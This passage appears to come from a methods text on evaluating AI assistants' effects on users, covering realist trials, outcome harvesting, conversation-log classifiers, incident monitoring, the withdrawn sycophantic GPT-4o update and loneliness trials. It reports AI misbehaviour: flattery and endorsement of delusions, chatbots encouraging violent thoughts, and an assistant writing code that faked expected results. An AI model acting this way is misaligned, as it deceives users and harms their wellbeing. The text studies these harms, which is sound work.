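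The benefit of an AI system for pathologists might depend on the department. In a small, non-specialist department, a pathologist may use the system for a second opinion and make more accurate diagnoses. Specialists in a large centre can already consult one another and order further tests, so their accuracy has less room to improve. They may benefit more from a system that screens out negative cases and reduces their workload. If so, a trial run only in specialist centres that measured only accuracy could miss most of the benefit.

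King and colleagues call their configurations tentative because they had not yet tested them with pathologists. The documents contained little about how pathologists would respond to the tools, so the researchers drew on general theories of how organisations adopt technology. Three of the configurations rest on the assumption that pathologists will trust a system if it explains its results. King and colleagues question this assumption because such explanations are rarely informative about individual decisions, and they suggest that rigorous evaluation would be a better basis for trust.

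*Chatbots to Improve Sexual and Reproductive Health* (Mills, Mangone et al., 2023) draws on 39 sources about sexual-health chatbots and 19 from other fields. Its configurations suggest that an anonymous, nonjudgmental chatbot may encourage people who find the subject embarrassing to seek information. Where any conversation about sex is taboo, some people may avoid the chatbot too. People who share a phone may also avoid it because others could see their messages.

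Mills and colleagues cite a source in which adolescent girls in India were much less likely than boys to use a chatbot designed for both. They suggest several reasons, including taboo and girls' more limited access to phones. Researchers could begin to separate these reasons by comparing girls and boys who have their own phones. If the gap disappeared, access would be the more likely explanation. The review covers publications from 2010 to 2022, so it provides little evidence about the assistants people use now.

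Sharifi, Namvar and colleagues (2024) studied language models in a realist review of 17 health-care product launches between January 2023 and February 2024, using 23 records from Factiva, a news database. Launch records can show what a product is supposed to do and for whom, but they are weak evidence of how patients and doctors respond after months of use.

Field studies that use other frameworks can also supply material for configurations. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, studied software that suggests how urgently a British family-doctor practice should deal with each patient's online request. Staff used it heavily at some practices and hardly at all at others. It suited practices where a dedicated team of doctors sorted large numbers of requests better than it suited others, including some where administrative staff sorted them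 under clinical supervision. An evaluator could turn this into a configuration about workload and staffing and test it at practices that have not yet installed the software.

General-purpose assistants are harder to study in this way because their users decide what to use them for. Evaluators of a pathology tool can derive a first theory from its one main task. But a pupil may use the same general-purpose assistant for help with algebra and for company, and each use would need its own configurations.

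### The dispute over realist trials

According to BetterEvaluation, a realist evaluation does not need a comparison group, because it mainly compares groups within the programme. This is a serious weakness when evaluators want to know whether the programme caused a pattern. If experienced caseworkers make fewer errors than new ones when both use the assistant, the same gap may have existed before they started using it.

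In *Realist randomised controlled trials* (2012), Bonell and colleagues argued that trials can test realist theories if researchers measure moderators and mediators. A moderator is a characteristic, such as experience, that the size of the effect depends on. A mediator is a change through which the effect occurs, such as caseworkers checking a smaller share of drafts.

Suppose the benefits office gives the assistant to caseworkers by lottery. The evaluators could fit the equation *Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cX* + *d*(*T* × *X*) + error, where *Y* is a caseworker's error rate, *T* is 1 for caseworkers with the assistant and *X* is 1 for those with long experience. The assistant's effect is *b* for new caseworkers and *b* + *d* for experienced ones, so *d* is the difference between the two effects. In the earlier example of test scores, *b* would be 0.2 and *d* would be −0.4.

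Mediators are harder to test. Evaluators can use the lottery to estimate how much the assistant reduces checking, but the lottery does not assign caseworkers to check more or less. Caseworkers who skip the evidence may also be the busiest, and might make more errors for that reason. Evaluators can test a mediator more rigorously by randomising a feature that changes it, as researchers did with two versions of a maths tutor in Turkish schools. The office could require a random half of the caseworkers with the assistant to open the evidence before signing.

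In a 2013 reply, Marchal, Van Belle and colleagues, including Pawson and Westhorp, called the idea of a realist trial an "oxymoron". In their view, trials infer causes from differences between groups, while realists look for the processes that generate outcomes. A mediator is a measured variable and may reveal little about how people reasoned. Marchal and colleagues also objected that trials try to cancel out the influence of context, which realists regard as part of the cause. *Exploring why animal health practices are (not) adopted among smallholders* argues more cautiously that controlling for context to isolate a "pure" effect may limit what researchers learn about when and for whom a programme works.

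Bonell and colleagues answered that randomisation is a way to create comparable groups and does not commit researchers to any philosophy of causation. A trial can also include varied sites and compare the effects between them. Their argument is stronger on whether an effect exists, because a realist explanation of a difference is worthless if the programme did not cause that difference. But their critics are right that researchers could not tell from a value of *d* well above zero what experienced caseworkers were thinking. Part of the disagreement is only about whether a trial with good interviews should be called "realist".

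Rybczynska-Bunt and colleagues combined the two approaches in their study of Engager, a programme for people leaving prison with common mental health problems. A randomised trial compared Engager with standard services, while the researchers prepared detailed case studies of 24 participants. For each case, they listed possible explanations and went back to the evidence to eliminate the weaker ones. One man, whom they call Adam, started using heroin again soon after his support ended, but then sought help instead of returning to crime. He said talking to his Engager worker had helped him slow down and think. He also said he felt in control again once his girlfriend left for treatment, so his recovery may have had more than one cause.

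The researchers concluded that Engager was more effective when its workers understood the participant in depth. However, all 24 participants came from the group that received the programme, so the case studies cannot show whether people without it made similar progress. The researchers also left out of the final comparison five participants who had dropped out soon after release and about whom they had too little information. The programme may have suited the other 19 better.

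### Explanations fitted afterwards, and unclear categories

A realist evaluator who has seen the results can nearly always find a configuration that fits them. Five yes-or-no features of context, such as whether an office is large or short of staff, define 32 kinds of setting. Many evaluations have fewer sites than that, so some combination of features is likely to match any pattern of results. Loosely defined terms also make it easier to fit an explanation to the results. In the review of sexual-health chatbots, embarrassment draws people to the chatbot and taboo keeps them away, but the two differ partly in degree. Unless researchers measure that degree separately from chatbot use, they can explain high use by embarrassment and low use by taboo.

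Revising the theory does not necessarily test it. In the aid programme, the evaluators narrowed their list to five configurations partly according to the funder's interests, so the 14 that disappeared were not all failed predictions. In *How is practitioner-led quality and safety improvement sustained across a whole hospital?*, a 2026 study, the researchers deliberately built their theories from surprises in the data rather than testing configurations written in advance. This is a reasonable way to find explanations, but the same data cannot also test them independently. The benefits office could develop its configurations with half of its teams, then use them to write down predictions for the other half before looking at that half's results.

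Evaluators also disagree about what counts as context. *Contextual factors and mechanisms that influence sustainability* defines it as everything that is not part of the programme, while *How does a video feedback intervention work for people with dementia* (2026) defines it as elements in the programme that enable or disable a mechanism. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo note that many studies present programme activities as mechanisms. For example, "Staff received training" describes a resource but not how the staff responded to it.

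To prepare for the new software, family doctors' practices replaced eight time-based labels, such as "24-hour", with three descriptions: urgent, soon and routine. Wilson and colleagues expected the share of patients at each level of urgency to stay about the same, but it changed significantly without any influence from the algorithm. An evaluator could class the new labels as context or as part of the programme. If they are context, comparing the practice before and after the launch would wrongly credit their effect to the software. If they are part of the programme, the practice still needs to know whether changing the labels alone could have had the same result.

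Trust is ambiguous in a similar way. Some caseworkers may trust computers before the assistant is launched, which is context, while others may come to trust the drafts by using them, which is part of a mechanism. Evaluators can tell the two apart by measuring trust before the launch and at intervals afterwards.

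## Finding effects that nobody predicted

Evaluators can measure trust before a launch only if they already think it might matter. To find effects that nobody thought of, they can start from observed changes instead of a list of expected ones.

### Evaluating without the goals

Michael Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation in 1972. The evaluator avoids learning what a programme is supposed to achieve and studies what it actually does. Scriven took the idea from consumer magazines. As Youker recounts in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (2024), product testers set their own standards and ignore what the designers were trying to do.

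In Youker's four steps, the evaluator chooses which effects to examine without referring to the programme's goals, finds out what happened, decides whether the programme could have caused it, and judges how good or bad it was. That judgement needs a standard other than the goals, and Scriven used the needs of the people affected. Youker considers a separate study of those needs unnecessary. Skipping it saves time but leaves more to the evaluator's discretion. If a lonely pensioner talks to an assistant every evening, for example, it is hard to call that a benefit or a harm without some idea of what the pensioner needs.

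At the benefits office, a goal-free evaluator would not know that the assistant was meant to speed up decisions. She would ask caseworkers, claimants and the appeal unit what had changed in the past year. She might learn that caseworkers no longer discuss difficult claims with each other, an effect missing from the office's map. In practice she would probably discover the goals within a day, and Youker reports that most evaluators he has met consider the method unworkable. He suspects that evaluators more commonly use a looser version, in which they may know the goals but give them no special weight. He counts outcome harvesting as an example.

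### Collecting changes and tracing them back

Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed outcome harvesting for work such as advocacy, where nobody can predict the results well enough to set targets. An outcome here means a change in what a person, group or organisation does. Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012), in *Outcome Harvesting*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Evaluators agree with the people who will use the findings on the questions to answer.
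2. They search documents and conduct interviews or surveys to find changes, and draft a short description of each.
3. They go through the drafts with the people who ran the programme, who correct them and add others.
4. They ask independent people who know about a change whether the description is right.
5. They analyse the descriptions together.
6. They help the users of the findings decide what to do.

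Each description states who changed what, when and where, and how the programme contributed. An invented example for the benefits office might read, "Since April, the town's two advice charities have attached a one-page summary to every claim, because they believe the assistant overlooks evidence on later pages." The charities can confirm or deny this, whereas "Claimants trust the office less" is too vague to check.

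The outside check matters because the first informants are usually the programme's own staff, who may prefer to report successes. The method's website, Outcome Harvesting (2025), recommends that somebody sufficiently independent of the programme lead it. But its overview, *About OH*, requires the check only for selected outcomes, and only where it is needed for credibility or deeper understanding.

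It is easier for an independent informant to confirm that a change happened than to confirm that the assistant caused it. To judge the cause, the informant has to guess what would have happened without the assistant, and the men who praised the Cambridge-Somerville programme had to make the same kind of guess. Wilson-Grau and Britt also acknowledge that a harvest contains only changes that informants know about. A developer's staff know little about what users do after closing the chat, so a harvest for an AI assistant should probably begin with teachers, caseworkers or users' families.

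### What users notice, and when

Users may not notice a slow change for years. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports hour-long interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university, all but one of whom used language models. One doctoral student had relied on ChatGPT to write code in R, a programming language for statistics, and eventually realised that they had forgotten how to set up a data frame, the basic table in which R stores data.

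According to Viana and colleagues, the loss became apparent only when the tool failed. The student spent two hours trying to get ChatGPT to perform a complicated operation but did not understand it well enough to describe it. The student then learned it from documentation and videos in half an hour. Soon afterwards, a graph stayed the same whatever data the student entered, because the assistant had written a function that generated the expected results. The student now consults other sources first.

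A user surveyed before those failures would probably have reported being satisfied. Interviewers may therefore learn more by asking users what happened the last time the assistant was wrong or unavailable than by asking whether their skills have declined.

Of the 36 students, 28 described overreliance and 20 described a decline in their own thinking or skills. The interviewer asked whether they were becoming more reliant, so it is unclear how many would have raised the subject unprompted. The researchers did not test anyone's skills. Nine of the 15 students who were not native English speakers also said the assistant put them on a more equal footing in academic work. One of them used it less as their English improved, though others felt that relying on it had weakened theirs.

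### Screening conversation logs

Conversation logs cover millions of people, compared with dozens for interviews. Researchers can use a language model to label each conversation according to written definitions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Such studies usually depend on the developer, because it holds the logs.

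Sharma and colleagues looked for "situational disempowerment", meaning that a person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each of these three harms in the remaining conversations, from "none" to "severe". Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as an expression of regret.

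| Category | What the classifier looked for | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms or encourages false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions or actions that involve their values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

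At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Rates this low are sensitive to small classifier errors. Suppose that 500 of a million conversations are truly severe. A classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 4 in every 10,000 of the others will flag about 800 conversations, half of them wrongly. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This suggests that large errors are rare, but it counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. They also warn against treating their rates as precise.

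Even a correct label describes only the text, not what happened in the user's life. A man who asks for a word-for-word break-up message may send it, rewrite it or change his mind. If he sends it, he may be glad he did, and without the assistant he might have copied a friend's wording. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues call most of what they measured "potential". They found a cluster of about 50 conversations in which users had sent messages drafted or coached by the assistant, and many of those users expressed regret. But people who regret a message may not return to the conversation to say so, and people who adopt a false belief may never realise it. The researchers therefore consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, although classifier errors could inflate them.

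User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or more vulnerable people had started giving ratings.

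A classifier with fixed categories can find only the effects its designers defined. Sharma and colleagues partly avoided this limit by having a model describe the flagged conversations and then grouping similar descriptions. They had defined "authority projection" as users treating the assistant as an authority, but one group contained the reverse, with users making the assistant call them "Master". The search was still one-sided, because the study had no category for people who became better informed or more confident in their own judgement.

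Single conversations also cannot show how a person changes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had requested them from OpenAI under European data protection law. The histories contain 138,000 conversations between December 2022 and January 2026. The share in which participants followed at least one of the model's suggestions about where to take the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%. However, the researchers recruited only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the sample excludes people who tried ChatGPT and soon gave up.

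Researchers can also start with a reported harm and work back to the conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 19 chat logs from users who reported psychological harm or from their families. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. To learn whether such replies make harm more likely, researchers would also need logs from similar users who were not harmed.

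### Why a trial can miss a rare harm

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant in a trial and none suffers a particular harm. If each user's risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest risk still compatible with the result at the 95% level. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For this trial, the highest compatible risk is about 3 in 1,000.

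If a trial of 1,000 people finds no cases of a harm, the upper bound on the risk is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which would be 300,000 people among 100 million users. Lowering the bound to 1,000 people would require a trial of 300,000 participants with no cases. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, 10,000 of the 100 million users would be harmed, but a trial of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of finding no cases.

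The calculation also assumes that participants resemble later users, that the trial lasts long enough for the effect to appear, and that somebody would recognise a case. Trials that exclude people with a history of psychosis, for example, provide little evidence that an assistant is safe for them.

### Complaints and incident reports

Some rare harms are first discovered when users complain or journalists report them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through its website. Removing duplicates and unusable entries from 237 submissions left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

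Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 accounts described delusional beliefs, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four accounts described a death by suicide. Loss of insight was much more common in the second-hand accounts. The researchers suggest that people in a delusional episode may not recognise it, so a system that accepted complaints only from users could miss some of the worst cases.

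Morrin and colleagues treat their findings as an early signal and do not estimate how common such harm is. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, and nobody verified the accounts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of reported incidents depends on how many people use a system, how often it harms them and how often somebody reports the harm. If use doubles and news coverage triples the share of harms that people report, reports rise sixfold even though the assistant harms users no more often than before.

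The measured rise in incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only six of the 12 concerned individual cases. The others were safety tests and broader accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The number of entries thus rose sixfold, while the researchers' estimate of the harms those entries described rose at least 5,000-fold, from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025.

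Drug regulators have long faced similar problems. They often know how many reports a drug has received but not how many people took it, so they compare the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for other drugs. The table applies this method to invented reports about AI assistants.

| | Reports of sleep loss | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | *a* = 30 | *b* = 270 | 300 |
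| All other assistants | *c* = 60 | *d* = 1,940 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is (*a*/(*a* + *b*)) / (*c*/(*c* + *d*)). Here it is 0.10/0.03, or 3.3, so sleep loss makes up over three times as large a share of the reports about assistant A as of the other reports. Under a common rule, which *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate* applies to a drug, a result is a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2 and a chi-square statistic is at least 4. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is 34 here, so the result for assistant A would meet all three conditions.

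The signal could still be misleading:

- **Unknown numbers of users.** If assistant A and its competitors each have 60 million users, A receives 0.5 reports of sleep loss per million users and the others receive 1. A has the higher ratio only because its users rarely complain about anything else.
- **Publicity.** If a newspaper story about assistant A and insomnia prompts 60 more people to report sleep loss, the ratio rises to 8.3.
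- **Duplicates.** If 20 of the 30 reports repeat cases already in the database, the ratio falls to 1.2 once somebody removes them. Duplication is common in news-based data. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents in the same database that Mengesha and colleagues searched.

The ratio can also be high because of why people use a product, rather than what the product does to them. *OpenVigil FDA* describes a signal suggesting that the antidepressant paroxetine causes depression. Probable explanations include reports that listed the condition being treated as a side effect, and cases in which the drug had failed. Similarly, lonely people may choose companion chatbots, and complaints about those chatbots would then often mention loneliness. If all assistants caused a harm equally often, however, the ratio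 would be close to 1 and the harm would not stand out.

Better records solve part of the problem. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it records how many miles the cars drive, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate incidents per mile. Calculating a comparable rate for AI assistants would require the number of users, or hours of use, that each set of complaints covers.

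### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed the problem.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

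Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual "offline" evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of tasks. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, which compares two versions of a product among real users, and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

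The warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before its release. Some said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over its testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

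A/B tests normally assign users at random, so OpenAI probably had a sound comparison between the two models. But the test compared immediate approval, which is a poor measure of a model that may be winning that approval through flattery. In its first statement on the withdrawal, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

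OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI detected the problem quickly, but anyone could see the flattery in a single reply. The graduate student's loss of R skills took far longer to become visible.

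OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and reliability, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Testers' judgements could now count against a model even when A/B results were good. The company also planned to improve its offline and A/B tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

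OpenAI's account gives no figures for the ratings or the A/B test and does not measure whether the update harmed anyone. To measure that, researchers would have to assign people to more and less flattering assistants and follow them. Among the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, most of those with a known date put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. That timing is suggestive, but growing use of chatbots could also explain it, and ChatGPT began using earlier conversations as context that April. The withdrawn update was in use for less than a week.

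## Following the same users for weeks or months

The flattery of the withdrawn GPT-4o update was visible in single replies, but any effect on users' lives might have taken months to develop. Researchers can look for slow social and emotional effects in two ways. In a longitudinal trial, they assign people to different assistants, or to none, and measure them repeatedly. In a panel survey, they ask the same people the same questions at intervals and let them use whatever assistants they like. Trials are better for establishing causes. Panels can run longer, and they cover the kinds of use people choose for themselves.

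### How the length of a trial affects its size

Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of *d* is about √(2/*n*). A trial has an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives *n* ≈ 16/*d*² people per group. For example, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* that they needed 64 people per group to detect a medium effect, conventionally *d* = 0.5.

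Suppose an assistant makes its users lonelier by 0.01 standard deviations a week. The table shows how many people a trial would need, and how many it would have to recruit if 2% of the remaining participants left each week.

| Length of trial | Effect by the end (*d*) | People needed at the end, per arm | Recruits needed, per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.04 | 10,000 | 10,800 |
| 12 weeks | 0.12 | 1,100 | 1,400 |
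| 26 weeks | 0.26 | 240 | 400 |
| 52 weeks | 0.52 | 60 | 170 |

Even after losing about two thirds of its participants, the year-long trial would need far fewer recruits than the four-week one. Researchers can reduce the required sample further by adjusting for each person's starting score, which multiplies it by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between starting and final scores. With a correlation of 0.8, the four-week trial would need 3,600 people per arm instead of 10,000.

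These figures assume that the effect grows at a constant rate, and it may not. If it levelled off at 0.1 standard deviations after ten weeks, a year-long trial would need 1,600 people per arm, and a trial with 60 per arm would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it. Measuring people every few weeks would at least show whether the effect was still growing.

Recruiting extra people makes up for the numbers lost to attrition but doesn't remove the bias that attrition can cause. Suppose each arm of a trial starts with 1,000 people, of whom 200 are very lonely and score 3.2 on a four-point scale, while the rest score 2.0. The average is 2.24 in both arms. If half of the very lonely people assigned to a chatbot drop out and nobody else leaves, the average in that arm falls to 2.13. The chatbot then seems to have reduced loneliness by 0.11 points, even though nobody's loneliness changed. To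 limit this bias, researchers can keep surveying people who stop using the assistant and analyse everyone as part of the group they were first assigned to.

### From a week of relief to a month of ChatGPT

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reported a benefit in an early week-long trial. One group talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only rated its loneliness once a day. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before the conversations and 30.7 after them, when it was about five points lower than the control group's. But loneliness declined similarly in both groups over the week, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline among its users. The clearest benefit was relief straight after a conversation. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%),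 although the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that asked US adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or a warmer and more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned conversation tasks. Some people could discuss anything, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or non-personal, such as how history had shaped technology.

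Participants completed four questionnaires, on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life. The table shows the differences at the end of the trial, in points on each scale. The last column gives the difference for each additional standard deviation of daily use.

| Outcome and scale | Average at first measurement | Neutral voice compared with text | Expressive voice compared with text | Personal compared with open topics | Longer daily use |
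|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0–5) | 3.23 | None reported | +0.03 (not significant) | None reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Participants were randomly assigned to use voice or discuss personal topics, but they chose how long to talk, so the results for longer use are correlations. People who talked more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, even after adjustment for their starting scores, but some may have talked more because their month was going badly.

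The trial had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial can therefore suggest which version of ChatGPT is better for people, but not whether using any version is better than not using a chatbot.

Even the comparison of voice with text is weaker than it looks, because the researchers adjusted it for daily use. Average use was 4.4 minutes a day in the text group, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, so the assigned mode probably affected how long people used the chatbot. For example, the expressive voice might draw people with little interest in chatbots into ten-minute conversations, while only enthusiasts type for that long. Comparing people with equal use would then compare enthusiasts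 in the text group with less interested people in the voice group, losing some of the benefit of random assignment.

The differences are also very small. A gap of 0.04 points in loneliness is about 0.05 standard deviations of the starting scores. By the 16/*d*² rule, detecting it would take about 5,900 people per arm, and the trial had about 330 for each mode. Adjusting for starting scores could make the trial large enough only if their correlation with the final scores was about 0.97, which would be very high for a questionnaire taken twice, a month apart. Another trial should repeat the comparison before developers rely on it.

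Attrition makes the trial's results more doubtful. The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. After random assignment, they excluded people who missed three consecutive days in a week, sent too few messages or didn't keep to their assigned mode. People who find a mode unpleasant are more likely to be excluded for these reasons. In the earlier example, losing a tenth of one arm produced a false effect of 0.11 points, which is larger than any difference in loneliness in the table of the trial's results.

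### What OpenAI's platform data added

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) compared the trial with ordinary use of the product. They ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

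In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, where participants could not choose their mode, voice users showed no clear increase in emotional cues, and the model produced more of them in text. Without the trial, an analyst might have concluded that voice makes conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues suggest instead that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

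Emotional use was also unevenly distributed in the platform data. Even among the heavy voice users, most triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, while a small number triggered them in over half of their conversations. An average can hide such a group. An average increase of 0.1 points in emotional dependence could mean that everyone became slightly more dependent, or that one person in twenty rose by two points and nobody else changed. In the trial, the heaviest users had the clearest declines in contact with other people and the clearest increases in dependence.

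Phang and colleagues followed the heavy voice users for up to three months. The frequency of emotional cues stayed level or fell for most of them and rose for a few. The logs contained too little about those few users' lives to show whether the model had encouraged the increase or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused it.

### Changing the model's warmth in small steps

Researchers can test whether a feature of an assistant causes attachment by varying only that feature. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings outsiders can modify. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that makes the model friendlier when added to its internal activations and more distant when subtracted. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5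 or 1 to create five doses. At the friendly end, the model joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. In simulated tests, it was harder for users to talk the model out of a style set by the vector than one set by written instructions.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between arms.

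In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, as ratings fell for the friendly versions and rose for the distant ones. Yet users of the friendly versions were about six points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5 and was lower at the strongest dose, possibly because people found so much warmth from a machine off-putting.

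Kirk and colleagues read this as "wanting" growing while "liking" faded, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. That share is hard to interpret because some people would fall into the category through random variation in their ratings. The comparison between arms is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a distant one.

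The friendly versions improved people's mood just after a conversation but had no measurable effect on their health over the month. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This rules out a large effect within four weeks, but it doesn't rule out a harm that grew by 0.01 standard deviations a week and reached 0.04 by the end.

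People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who used the model once and returned about a month later. The politics group had better emotional health than these people, while the emotional group was no different. This suggests that the emotional conversations were unhelpful rather than harmful. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of topics.

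### Three weeks of flattering advice

After OpenAI withdrew its update, nobody knew what longer exposure to flattery would have done. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. Four of them involved a single sitting. In one, people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral model. Those who had used the flattering model expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18). In another, participants tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one.

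The remaining study was a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group with no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations, mostly about questionable decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with users of the neutral version, users of the flattering version came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice (*d* = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 vs. 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20), though they spent as much time with other people.

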